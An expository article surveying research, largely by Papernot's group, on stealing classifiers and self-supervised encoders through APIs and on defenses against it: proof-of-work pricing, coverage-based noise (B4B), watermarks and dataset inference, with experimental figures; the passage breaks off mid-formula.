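# Nicolas Papernot on defending against model extraction and the stealing of self-supervised encoders

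## How a model or an encoder is copied through its API

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a copy of a machine learning model on the outputs it returns for queries. The copier never sees the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Many companies sell access to a model through an API, an interface that takes a customer's input and returns the model's output. With only this access, the copier can send many inputs and train a second model on the input-output pairs. Researchers call the original the victim model.

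Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, has worked on model extraction since 2016, when it was a specialist's topic. He studied attacks at first and later mostly defenses. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three rival laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation is the training of a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a model without permission is a form of model extraction.

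### Early attacks, and two reasons to copy

Some models can be copied with simple algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, started with logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each of the d features of an input x by a weight, adds the products and a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability p. Since ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β, each answer that includes p gives one linear equation in the d+1 unknowns (the weights w and β), and d+1 queries are normally enough to solve for them. They tested the attack on a model they had trained in their own account on Amazon's service. With 650 queries in 70 seconds, they produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested. This algebra no longer worked when a service returned only the predicted class, but other attacks still did, though they needed up to 100 times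 more queries for some kinds of model.

Papernot's own early attack made do with labels alone. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted to fool a remote image classifier with adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference while the model gets them wrong. Crafting these normally requires the model's parameters. So they trained a local substitute:

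1. Collect a few images of the right general sort, for instance ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Ask the victim for their labels and train the substitute on them.
3. Shift each image a little in the direction in which the substitute's output changes, which gives new images near the places where the classifier switches from one answer to another.
4. Query the victim on the new images, retrain, and repeat.

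They then crafted adversarial examples against the substitute, whose parameters they had, and sent them to the victim, a network hosted by the company MetaMind. The victim misclassified 84.24% of them. The substitute did not have to be a good classifier for this, as long as its decision boundaries roughly matched the victim's.

That difference became the center of a 2020 blog post, Jagielski and Papernot's *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020). Some copiers are after theft: they want to stop paying for the API, or to make money from the copy. Others are after reconnaissance, where the copy is a stepping stone to a further attack, such as fooling the victim or learning about its training data. A thief wants accuracy, a copy that is often right on the task. A copier doing reconnaissance wants fidelity, a copy that often agrees with the victim, mistakes included. The paper behind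 the post, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues' *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), defines both as probabilities over inputs x with correct labels y:

- accuracy = Pr[copy(x) = y]
- fidelity = Pr[copy(x) = victim(x)]

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the victim model makes mistakes. If the victim is right on 90% of inputs, a copy that is right on all of them agrees with the victim on only 90%, so its fidelity is 90%.

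Fidelity is also harder to achieve than accuracy for anyone who copies by training. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, and arithmetic on graphics chips varies slightly from run to run. Jagielski and colleagues repeated an extraction from the same labeled data on a small clothing-image task and got copies that matched the victim on about 93.4% of test images. Using the victim's own random choices raised this only to 93.7%. For accuracy, they needed only 250 queries to a victim that recognized house numbers, plus a large stock of unlabeled images, to train a copy that was right 95.82% of the time, against 97.36% for the victim.

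In that last experiment, the copier already had the victim's training images and used the victim only to label them. Queries can be in-distribution, meaning they resemble the victim's training data, or out-of-distribution, meaning they come from some other source. The choice can determine whether copying works at all. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries, their substitute models could not learn.

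### Encoders and what they return

All of these victim models were classifiers, with a fixed list of possible answers. By 2022, companies such as OpenAI and Cohere were selling access to encoders. An encoder turns an input into a vector of numbers, called its representation, for other models to use. A common type of encoder returns 2,048 numbers for an image.

Encoders usually come from self-supervised learning, which means training on unlabeled data with a task made from the data itself. SimCLR, a widely used method for images, makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping it and distorting its colors. It then adjusts the encoder until versions of the same picture get similar vectors and versions of different pictures get dissimilar ones. The customer later supplies labels for a specific job, called a downstream task, such as sorting images of clothing, and trains a small model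 for it on the encoder's representations. Because one encoder can serve many such tasks, a copy of it is worth more than a copy of any one classifier. The original can also be expensive to train. A 2020 estimate put the cost of training a large BERT, a language encoder, at potentially over a million dollars.

Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, a paper on which Papernot was the senior author, asked how easily such an encoder could be copied. Their main method, direct extraction, is very simple. The copier sets up a new network and sends the same image to both the victim and the new network. A loss function measures how far apart the two output vectors are, and the training program adjusts the copy's parameters to reduce that loss, then repeats this with more images. The victim's vector takes the place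 of the label used in ordinary training. The copier needs neither labels nor altered versions of the images.

The attack depends heavily on the loss function. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the copy's vector and the victim's, which trains the copy to match the victim's exact numbers, one image at a time. InfoNCE trains the copy to make its vector for an image more similar to the victim's vector for that image than to the vectors for the other images in the batch, so the copy learns how the victim arranges images relative to one another. Sha, He and colleagues (2023) independently built a similar attack. In *Can't Steal?*, they describe the other images' vectors as anchors that help to locate each one.

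A more elaborate attack uses the projection head, a small network that SimCLR places on top of the encoder during training and that developers normally discard afterwards. Dziedzic and colleagues tried to reconstruct the head and copy the encoder through it. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, this copy scored 59.9%, worse than the 76.9% for direct extraction.

### How good the copies were

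To score an encoder, the researchers froze it, trained a single layer on its representations for a downstream task, and measured the accuracy on test images. They trained a victim encoder on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, and it scored 79.0% on the CIFAR10 task. The copy that scored 76.9% took 9,000 queries. On STL10, another set of everyday photographs, the copy scored 67.1% and the victim 67.9%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the copy scored higher than the victim, with 67.3% against 65.1%.

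The queries in this experiment came from the CIFAR10 test set, which has 10,000 images. Unless the researchers scored the copy only on the 1,000 images they hadn't used as queries, its CIFAR10 score is based mostly on images it had already trained on, though without their labels. The STL10 and SVHN scores don't have this problem, and on those datasets the copy comes about as close to the original.

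The larger experiment used a public encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. The copies below used the InfoNCE loss and queries from ImageNet's training images.

| Downstream task | Victim | 50,000 queries | 100,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.9% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| STL10 | 94.9% | 64.9% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 85.8% |
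| CIFAR10 | 90.33% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| SVHN | 79.39% | 62.1% | 61.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 71.45% | 35.1% | 38.9% | 53.4% | 57.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the copy made with 250,000 queries, about a fifth as many as the victim's training images, is within two points of the victim, and the copy made with 50,000 is only 3.4 points behind. Fashion-MNIST is too easy to separate good encoders from mediocre ones. CIFAR100 is a better test. The best copy trails by more than 14 points there, though it was still improving with every batch of queries. The SVHN row drops to 48.3% and then jumps by 23 points, so any single cell is weak evidence on its own.

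With 200,000 queries, the choice of loss function had a large effect. A copy trained with mean squared error scored 22.6% on CIFAR100, less than half the score of a copy trained with InfoNCE.

Using the victim's own training images made little difference. With 50,000 ImageNet images that the victim had never seen, the copy scored 35.3% on CIFAR100, against 35.1% with training images. Images from a different source slowed the attack but did not stop it. When the copier queried the CIFAR10 victim with images of house numbers, the copy scored 59.3% on CIFAR10 after 10,000 queries and 71.8% after 50,000, still below the score from 9,000 in-distribution queries.

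### Why a vector reveals more than a label

A label that picks one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while the CIFAR10 encoder returned 512 numbers per image. Photographs of a cat on a lawn and a cat on a sofa get the same label but different vectors, and the difference reflects how the encoder treats lawns, sofas and much else. Each vector therefore constrains the copy in hundreds of ways, whereas a label only places the image on one side of a boundary. Dziedzic and colleagues suspected that this makes encoders easier to copy than classifiers, and they tested the idea on one victim encoder. A copy trained on its representations reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10. When they added a classification layer to the same encoder and trained a copy on its labels, the copy reached 66.9%.

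On SVHN the gap was far wider, 69.6% against 38.1%, but that comparison is unfair. The labels named CIFAR10's classes, such as cats and trucks, so a copy could learn to predict them without learning much about digits. The fair comparison is on CIFAR10, where the gap of 8.6 points shows that returning this encoder's vectors gave away more than returning its labels. The experiment doesn't show that length is the reason, because the answers differed in content as well as length.

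Sha and colleagues, using mean squared error, also found that copying from representations worked better than copying from labels in every case they tried. When the copier queried a SimCLR encoder with CIFAR10 images, copies made from representations agreed with the victim on 78.5% of downstream answers, and copies made from labels agreed on 71.2%. With house numbers as queries, the figures were 50.7% and 19.2%. The advantage of representations seems real, and it was greatest when the copier had the wrong data. Returning a full list of class probabilities did not close the gap. With STL10 images as queries, copying from probabilities gave an accuracy of 35.9%, and copying from representations gave 50.0%.

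Text encoders proved at least as easy to copy. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, a 2023 workshop paper, Dziedzic, Boenisch, Papernot and colleagues copied encoders that turn sentences into vectors, using up to 40 times fewer queries than the victim had training examples. Tamber, Xian and Lin objected in *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) that the attacker in this work knew the victim's architecture and training data, which a customer of a real API often does not, and that the benchmark was easy.

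They then dropped those assumptions and copied two commercial products, OpenAI's and Cohere's leading text encoders, for under $300. On a broad set of document-search tasks, where a higher score means that relevant documents rank nearer the top, their larger copy of Cohere's encoder scored 47.1 against the original's 52.8, and their larger copy of OpenAI's scored 46.7 against 52.5. OpenAI's vectors are three times as long as Cohere's (3,072 numbers against 1,024), yet the two copies fell short by almost the same amount. This is some evidence against the rule that longer vectors always make an encoder easier to steal. The evidence is weak because Cohere's encoder probably shares its architecture with the copies, which would have made it easier to copy.

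### Defenses before, during and after

Dziedzic and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, sort defenses by when they act. Some act before or during the copying. The owner can require a user to complete a proof of work, a puzzle that takes computation to solve and almost none to check, before reading an answer. One version makes the puzzle harder as the user's answers reveal more about the training data, as measured by differential privacy. The owner can also add small errors to the outputs or monitor queries for signs of an attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, stress that existing defenses trade off security against a model's usefulness. Errors that spoil a copy can also spoil the answers for paying customers.

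Other defenses are used after a suspicious model has been found. A watermark is a secret behavior that the owner trains into a model to make copies recognizable. Dataset inference statistically tests whether the suspect model contains information about the owner's private training data. Dziedzic and colleagues examined five existing defenses from both groups and found that none could easily be adapted to encoders, partly because several rely on labels, which encoders do not have. They considered the after-the-fact methods, particularly watermarking, the most promising.

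## Making copying costly while it happens

A proof of work requires users to spend computing time to get a model's answers but, unlike added errors, leaves those answers correct. The idea goes back to a 1993 proposal to fight junk mail by making a sender's computer solve a small puzzle before each email. One puzzle barely delays someone writing to a friend, but a spammer has to solve millions. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), with Papernot as senior author, applied the idea to model extraction. Because honest customers may also send thousands of queries, the researchers wanted puzzles that stay easy for them but get much harder for people copying the model.

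### From a query to a puzzle

When a batch of queries arrives, the defense works as follows:

1. The server estimates the privacy cost of the answers, meaning how much they would reveal about the training data.
2. It adds this cost to the user's running total.
3. It compares the total with what a legitimate user would have run up after the same number of queries.
4. It turns the difference into a waiting time, and the waiting time into a puzzle.
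5. The user's computer solves the puzzle, the server checks the solution, and the user gets the answers.

Privacy cost is a concept from differential privacy, a theory of how much an output depends on any one training record. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible outputs and every two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record. When ε and δ are small, the output would have been almost as likely without that record, so it reveals little about it. In the variant that the researchers used, the costs of separate answers add up, and the server needs to store only one number per user.

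To price each query, they used PATE, a method that Papernot and others had published in 2017. The owner splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers vote on the class of the query, and PATE adds random noise to the vote counts before picking a winner. If nearly all the teachers agree, no single record could have changed the result, and the cost is low. If the vote is close, the cost is high. The researchers measured closeness by the chance that the noise changes the winner:

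½ · Σ erfc((n_top − n_i) / 2σ)

Here n_top is the number of votes for the leading class, n_i is the number for each other class, and σ is the size of the noise. erfc falls quickly from 1 toward 0 as the lead grows. For CIFAR10 they used 50 teachers and σ = 2, so a vote of 30 to 20 gives a chance of about 0.0002, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives 0.24.

The teachers' votes only set the cost of each query. The answer still comes from the owner's original model, which needs no retraining and loses no accuracy. The teachers tend to disagree on images unlike the training data, so copiers who rely on such images run up costs faster than legitimate users, up to seven times as fast in the tests. Counting queries would not have separated the two groups, because a copier using such images could match a legitimate user's accuracy after the same number of queries.

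A simple regression predicts a legitimate user's total cost from the number of queries. The server takes the absolute difference x between this prediction and the actual total, and sets the delay with the exponential function a^x. The owner chooses a, and the researchers used 1.0075, which kept a legitimate user's total time below twice the original.

The puzzle is HashCash, which Bitcoin also uses for mining. The server sends a text, and the user's computer has to find an ending for it such that a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of bits, turns the whole into a string starting with k zeros. In practice, the computer can only do this by trial and error. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so a solution takes 2^k tries on average, while the server can check it with a single hash. Twenty zeros take about a million tries, and seven more multiply that by 128, to about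 134 million. The original HashCash counted zeros in hexadecimal digits, so each extra zero meant 16 times the work. The researchers switched to counting bits, so each extra zero only doubles it.

### Who had to wait

The researchers tested the defense on four image datasets against eight attacks. To represent a legitimate user, they sent random in-distribution images that were not in the victim model's training data. The results below are for CIFAR10, where the victim's accuracy was 95.6%. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the victim's answers.

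| Who sends the queries | Images | Queries | Time before | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | In-distribution | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| MixMatch copier | In-distribution | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Jacobian copier | A few in-distribution, then altered | 9,000 | 148 s | 200 s | 30.5% |
| Knockoff copier | CIFAR100 | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s (6.6 hours) | 64.0% |
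| Knockoff copier | CIFAR100 | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s (24 hours) | 87.8% |
| Data-free copier | Synthetic | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.15% |

The Knockoff copier, which sends ordinary photographs from another source, waited 131 times as long as the legitimate user for the same number of queries (9,000). The Jacobian copier, which uses Papernot's attack from 2016, faced little delay, but its copy was poor.

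MixMatch, a training method that learns from labeled and unlabeled images together, was used to make the 250-query copy of the house-number model. Here it produced the best copy in the table, with a delay of 31 seconds. The defense gives harder puzzles to users who send unusual data, but this copier sends random in-distribution images, just as a legitimate user does. Any copier who already has such images can escape the defense in the same way. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) find that most existing defenses also assume a copier will send unusual data. They call this assumption increasingly unreliable, because large models now train on broad public data that a copier may have too.

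The data-free copier has no real images and trains a second network to invent queries. Its attack slowed by a factor of 9 on CIFAR10, 5 on house numbers and 19 on handwritten digits. That is a modest penalty given that its queries look least like a customer's, although the attack was already slow. The result depends heavily on how the owner measures privacy cost. When the researchers measured it using the training images most similar to a query as the teachers, the data-free attack on CIFAR10 would have taken over 7,000 years, and the legitimate user's time still rose by only about a fifth.

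The defense also requires extra computation from the model's owner. Answering 64 CIFAR10 queries took 0.25 seconds without the PATE calculation and 1.03 seconds with it. For images of house numbers, the time rose from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds. Other measures, such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes, added almost no time. But a copier can calculate them from the model's answers, whereas the PATE calculation requires the training data.

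### Copiers who know about the puzzles

A copier who knows how the defense works can try to pick queries with a low privacy cost. The researchers built one that sent the images its own copy was most confident about. This lowered the privacy cost, but it usually also lowered the copy's accuracy, because a copy learns little from easy images. They then built a stronger copier that knew the exact privacy cost of every image in advance. This knowledge didn't help with in-distribution images, which all had about the same privacy cost.

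The informed copier's strategy sometimes helped a great deal with out-of-distribution images. Under the nearest-image measure, the copier sent 25,000 ImageNet photographs to the house-number model in 254 seconds, slightly less than the legitimate user needed, and got a copy with 88.3% accuracy. On CIFAR10 the same strategy failed, with a delay of almost 39 hours. The researchers reply that a real copier could estimate how much work a query requires only after getting the answer, too late to choose which queries to send. That is a fair reply to this attack, though the difficulty of each puzzle gives the copier some information about which images require more work.

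Faster hardware is a more serious problem. Adam Back, who invented HashCash, argued that making a puzzle hard to split among machines adds little protection, because a copier can give each machine a different puzzle. The researchers cite this argument, which counts against their defense. If 100 processors shared the puzzles, the Knockoff copier's 24 hours would shrink to less than half an hour.

Computing time is also cheap. Fukuda (2023), in *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, separately tested proof of work on CIFAR10 with 5,000 queries. The copiers took six to eight times as long as the ordinary user, but the slower of them used only 11.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost about 360 yen (less than three US dollars) at the price Fukuda assumed. The ordinary user waited an average of 9.6 seconds per query, compared with about 0.02 seconds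 in the 2022 experiment, so a different calibration can make customers wait much longer.

In *How to Keep a Model Stealing Adversary Busy?*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) suggest two alternatives that do not depend on the copier's hardware. One is to charge more for queries that reveal more. The other is proof of elapsed time, in which the user's processor has to sit idle for a set period. This saves energy but needs processors with special security instructions.

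The server also has to know which queries come from the same user. In a Sybil attack, the copier spreads the queries over many fake accounts. The delay grows exponentially with an account's excess cost, so ten accounts with a tenth of the excess each can together wait far less than one account with all of it. The researchers point out that the copier must still solve puzzles for every account, but this does not restore the exponential penalty. They also propose, but did not test, setting each puzzle's difficulty from the current query's cost alone, without a running total, so that splitting the queries would not reduce the delay. This would not stop a MixMatch copier, whose individual queries have low costs, and it could make an honest customer wait a long time for an occasional odd image.

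Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) found in *FlowGuard* that spreading queries over many accounts defeated a detector that watches each account, but not a filter that examines each query separately. This gives some later support for judging queries one by one. Providers can also limit how many accounts one person opens, which *D-ADD* (2025) describes as common practice. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report suggest that a determined copier can get around such limits.

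### Why these defenses fail for encoders

Calibrated proof of work relies on PATE, which counts teachers' votes for each class. Encoders have no classes, so each teacher returns a vector of 2,048 numbers and PATE has no votes to count. In their paper on encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues considered measuring how much the input image's pixels vary, but this would not show how much the model's answer reveals.

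The defense also needs a typical user to compare others with. A classifier's customers will probably send images like its training data, but an encoder's customers may send almost anything because their downstream tasks differ. The owner could still require users to solve a small fixed puzzle for each query to keep them from flooding the service, but this would slow customers and copiers equally.

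Noise in the outputs looked more promising at first. In a simple test, the researchers added random numbers to the representations. The copy lost up to 10% in accuracy, and legitimate users lost around 1 to 2%. The detailed results are less encouraging. The copy suffered when the noise had an average of 10, which shifts every number in the vector upward. With noise of the same spread that averaged zero, the copy did about as well as the legitimate user's classifier at every noise level:

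| Spread of the noise | User, average 10 | Copy, average 10 | User, average 0 | Copy, average 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 65.7% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 63.4% |

The constant shift seems to have caused most of the damage to the copy, and a copier could remove it by subtracting the average of all the vectors received. The researchers tested the defense only against a copier who did not adapt to it.

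Prediction poisoning, a more refined defense, uses errors chosen to push a copy's training in the wrong direction. For an encoder, the owner would have to simulate both the copier's training and the customer's, and find errors that harm only the copier's. That requires guessing the copier's loss function and knowing the labels of the customer's task. An owner with many customers would have to do this for many tasks at once.

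Detecting the attack from its queries is no easier. PRADA, a well-known detector, looks for unusual distances between a user's queries, but it misses copiers who send only natural photographs. The researchers tried to catch copiers who send two altered versions of the same image, as some training methods require, by comparing each new output with the user's earlier ones. At a middle setting, their detector wrongly matched 15.5% of unrelated pairs and missed 21.3% of pairs that came from the same image. It cannot detect direct extraction, the best attack in their study, which needs each image only once.

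### Charging by how much of the encoder a user sees

A year later, Dziedzic returned to the problem without Papernot, leading the project that produced *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023). *B4B* replaced privacy cost with a measure that works on vectors. A customer with one task, such as sorting pictures of clothing, gets representations that lie close together, while someone copying the whole encoder needs representations from all over the space of possible vectors. B4B therefore penalizes users according to the share of this space that their answers have covered.

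The server measures coverage by dividing the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, and counting how many a user has reached. It assigns vectors to buckets with a hash function that tends to put similar vectors together. In the tests, 50,000 queries from an ordinary downstream task reached less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs reached 80%.

The charge is noise in the representations. If c is the share of buckets filled, the settings in the main experiment give noise with a standard deviation of

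σ = 10⁻⁶ · (10^(7.5c) − 1)

At 30% coverage, σ is about 0.0002, which is too small to matter. At 80% it is 1, and a σ of about 0.5 is already enough to reduce a classifier trained on the representations to guessing. The server could also charge money or require proof of work, so B4B can supply the measure of suspicious use that proof of work lacked for encoders.

B4B counters Sybil attacks by changing each account's vectors differently, for example by shuffling the numbers or multiplying the vector by a secret matrix. A customer's classifier works almost as well on the changed vectors. But a copier with several accounts first has to convert all the vectors to a common form, which requires sending some of the same images through more than one account.

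The researchers defended an encoder trained on ImageNet and measured accuracy on CIFAR10 as the downstream task. The copiers below used ImageNet photographs.

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | Whole CIFAR10 dataset | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copier, one account | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Copier, one account | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copier, two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | – | 39.6% |
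| Copier, six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | – | 26.6% |

More queries ordinarily make a better copy, but with B4B the single-account copier did worse with 100,000 queries than with 50,000 because the later answers were so noisy. Legitimate users lost less than one point on every task. The researchers also tested constant noise for comparison, and it hurt users and copiers about equally. Copies made despite B4B still had around 70% accuracy on the easy Fashion-MNIST task.

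The protection against Sybil attacks is less certain. The copiers in the test had 100,000 queries in total and used 10,000 per account to learn the conversion, so ten accounts would have left none for copying. But the main experiment used affine transformations, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector. Converting between two accounts is then a linear algebra problem, much like the one Tramèr and colleagues solved to copy logistic regression. For vectors of 2,048 numbers, 2,049 suitable images sent through both accounts would determine the conversion exactly if the answers had no noise. Accounts with low coverage get almost no noise, so a careful copier might need far fewer than 10,000 shared images and could use many more accounts. The owner can make the transformation harder to undo by turning the vectors into strings of zeros and ones, but this lowered a legitimate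 user's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 90.4% to 88.8%.

B4B also relies on honest customers having narrow needs. A company that wants to make a large and varied photo library searchable would cover much of the embedding space and get noisy vectors, unless the owner relaxed the limit. An attacker who wants the encoder for only one kind of image can stay within the same limit as a legitimate customer.

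## Proving that an encoder was copied

A copier who gets past these defenses may offer the copy through a rival API. The owner then has to show that the rival's encoder is a copy rather than a similar one trained independently. Papernot's group worked on this problem in 2022, starting with a watermark.

### A secret rotation

Because SimCLR trains an encoder to ignore alterations, the encoder's vectors reveal little about how a picture was cropped or blurred. Dziedzic and colleagues chose to make the vectors reveal one alteration, rotation. They rotated one version of each training image by an angle between 0 and 180 degrees and another by an angle between 180 and 360. Alongside its normal task, they trained the encoder to produce vectors from which a small extra network could tell which range the angle came from. A copy trained on the encoder's vectors also picks up these traces of rotation.

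To check a suspect encoder, the owner runs rotated images through it and passes the vectors to the small network. With an unrelated encoder, the network is right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. With a copy of a CIFAR10 encoder made from 10,000 queries, the network did better than guessing, with a p-value of 6.34 × 10⁻¹⁴, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. The effect size was small, at 0.07, which would mean about 57% correct guesses if it is a difference in success rates. For a copy made from 50,000 queries, it was 0.11.

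The researchers admit that the method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that honest encoders do not reveal the same rotation. This is doubtful because predicting an image's rotation is an established way to train encoders without labels, and an encoder trained that way could look stolen. The second is that guessing the secret and removing it would take a copier nearly as much work as training from scratch. The researchers thought this likely but did not test it. The owner also has to build the watermark in during training, so adding one to an encoder already in use means retraining it.

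This paper considered watermarks the most promising defense, but within months the group preferred a test based on the training data, which the owner already has. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that other researchers had repeatedly removed watermarks by deleting parts of a network, training it further or rounding its parameters, and that retraining a large encoder to add one is impractical. The group did not try to remove its own rotation watermark. The retraining objection has since weakened, because the method in *ArmSSL* (2026) adds a watermark by fine-tuning a finished encoder. The owner checks for it by comparing the vectors that a suspect encoder produces for secret pairs of images.

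### Why the test for classifiers did not carry over

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) introduced the idea for classifiers in *Dataset Inference*. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundaries, where its answer switches from one class to another, away from the training images. A copy inherits some of this pattern, so the victim's private training images should also lie unusually far from the copy's boundaries.

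They estimated the distance for each image by adding noise in a random direction until the predicted class changed, and repeated this 30 times per image. This method requires only predicted labels. With full access to the suspect model, they could instead calculate the smallest change that produces each wrong class. A small regression model, trained on the victim's distances for private and public images, turned these distances into a score. A t-test then compared the average scores of the private and public images.

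A simple linear classifier shows where the signal comes from. Suppose each example has a useful part and D random numbers with variance σ². After one pass through the data, the weights on the random numbers are a sum over all the training examples. When the classifier is then run on a training example, it multiplies that example's random numbers by weights that include their own contribution. This adds Dσ² on average to the example's margin, a measure of its distance from the boundary. For a new example, the random numbers add zero on average. Random variation can easily hide this difference for one image, but much less easily for an average over many. Dataset inference therefore works where membership inference, which tries to decide whether a particular record was in the training data, does little better than random guessing.

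With ten private images, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ for a CIFAR10 copy trained on the victim's labels and 0.675 for an unrelated model. On CIFAR100, the p-value for the same kind of copy was about 0.1, too high to conclude that the model was copied. In most of the attacks tested, the owner had to reveal fewer than 50 private images.

An encoder has no classes, so it has no decision boundaries. In their first paper on encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues instead compared the encoder's loss, which measures how badly it does at its training task, on private and public images. The signal was much weaker than for classifiers. They suspected that encoders memorize less because their training alters the images heavily.

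### Comparing where the vectors lie

The later paper looks at how the vectors are distributed. A trusted third party, which the researchers call the arbitrator, does the following:

1. Split the private training images into two parts, P1 and P2.
2. Run P2 through the suspect encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors. This describes them as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, ten of them for CIFAR10.
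3. Run P1 and a set N of unseen test images through the same encoder. Calculate the log-likelihood of each vector, which is high where the clouds are dense.
4. Average the log-likelihoods to get u_P for P1 and u_N for N, and compare them with a one-sided t-test.

The null hypothesis, which the arbitrator tries to reject, is

u_P ≤ u_N

If the suspect learned from the private images, directly or through the victim's outputs, P1 should resemble P2 more closely than N does, and u_P should be higher. All three sets are equally new to an independent encoder. When the p-value is below 0.05, the arbitrator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the encoder is stolen. A higher p-value is inconclusive, because the suspect may be independent or may be a copy that learned too little for the test to detect.

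The results below are for a victim trained on CIFAR10. Each copy took 50,000 queries.

| Encoder | Images used for queries or training | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | CIFAR10 | 87.4% | 5.61 × 10⁻⁸² |
| Copy | CIFAR10 | 84.8% | 8.73 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Copy | ImageNet | – | 0.0063 |
| Copy | STL10 | 86.8% | 0.0104 |
| Copy | SVHN | 61.2% | 0.0397 |
| Independent | CIFAR100 | 73.8% | 0.367 |
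| Independent | SVHN | 57.5% | 0.296 |

The test gets every row right, but its strongest evidence of copying comes from the least realistic attack. CIFAR10 has only 10,000 images outside its training set, so at least 40,000 of the CIFAR10 copier's 50,000 queries were the victim's supposedly private training images. The STL10 copier is closer to a real outsider and made a slightly better copy, but the evidence against that copy was far weaker and would not have met a stricter threshold of 0.01. A stricter threshold might well be necessary, since an owner who tests 20 encoders that were not copied at 0.05 can expect about one false accusation.

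### More queries and disguises

Dziedzic and colleagues report that the p-value falls as the copier sends more queries, because a better copy carries more of the victim's knowledge. For a victim trained on ImageNet, the trend is uneven:

| Images used for queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.321 | 0.108 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| SVHN | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
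| STL10 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR10 | 8.51 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.092 | 0.0001 | – |

In the CIFAR10 row, the evidence of copying is overwhelming at 10,000 queries and inconclusive at 30,000, although the copy made with 30,000 queries was more like the victim. The paper also gives two p-values for the CIFAR10 victim, 5.61 × 10⁻⁸² and 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁶. Both are conclusive, but the exact size of these p-values means little.

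A copier may also disguise the copy's vectors. The researchers tried shuffling the numbers in each vector, inserting zeros, and applying a linear transformation such as scaling. For the CIFAR10 copy made with CIFAR10 images, the p-values stayed between 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. This makes sense because the arbitrator fits a new mixture to the vectors the suspect returns and doesn't need to match them with the victim's.

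Further training hides copying much better. The researchers further trained a copy of an encoder trained on house numbers, using 50,000 CIFAR10 images. After 10 passes through the images, the p-value was still 8.73 × 10⁻⁶, but after 25 it was 0.68. Training an independent encoder took 100 passes in the same study, so the copier could hide the theft with about a quarter as many. Maini and colleagues had argued that this kind of failure is acceptable because the copier has to spend more and the model drifts away from the original. Whether it is acceptable here depends on how much of the copy's quality survived the extra training, which the researchers did not report.

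### Two measures of similarity

The same paper introduced two scores that measure how closely a copy matches the victim encoder. They serve the same purpose as fidelity does for classifiers, but don't require a downstream task. The arbitrator can also use them as supporting evidence.

The cosine score compares the directions of the two encoders' vectors, a and b, for the same image:

C = |a·b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

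The researchers centered the vectors and averaged C over 20,000 private images. Copies of the CIFAR10 victim scored between 0.50 and 0.95, and independent encoders scored below 0.001. This clearly separates the two groups, but shuffling the numbers in a copy's vectors reduced its score from 0.504 to 0.002. The linear transformation left the score at 0.504, which suggests it was mild, since multiplying the vectors by a secret matrix, as B4B does, would normally change their directions.

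The mutual information score estimates how much one encoder's vectors reveal about the other's. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out the vectors are, the mutual information of victim v and suspect s is

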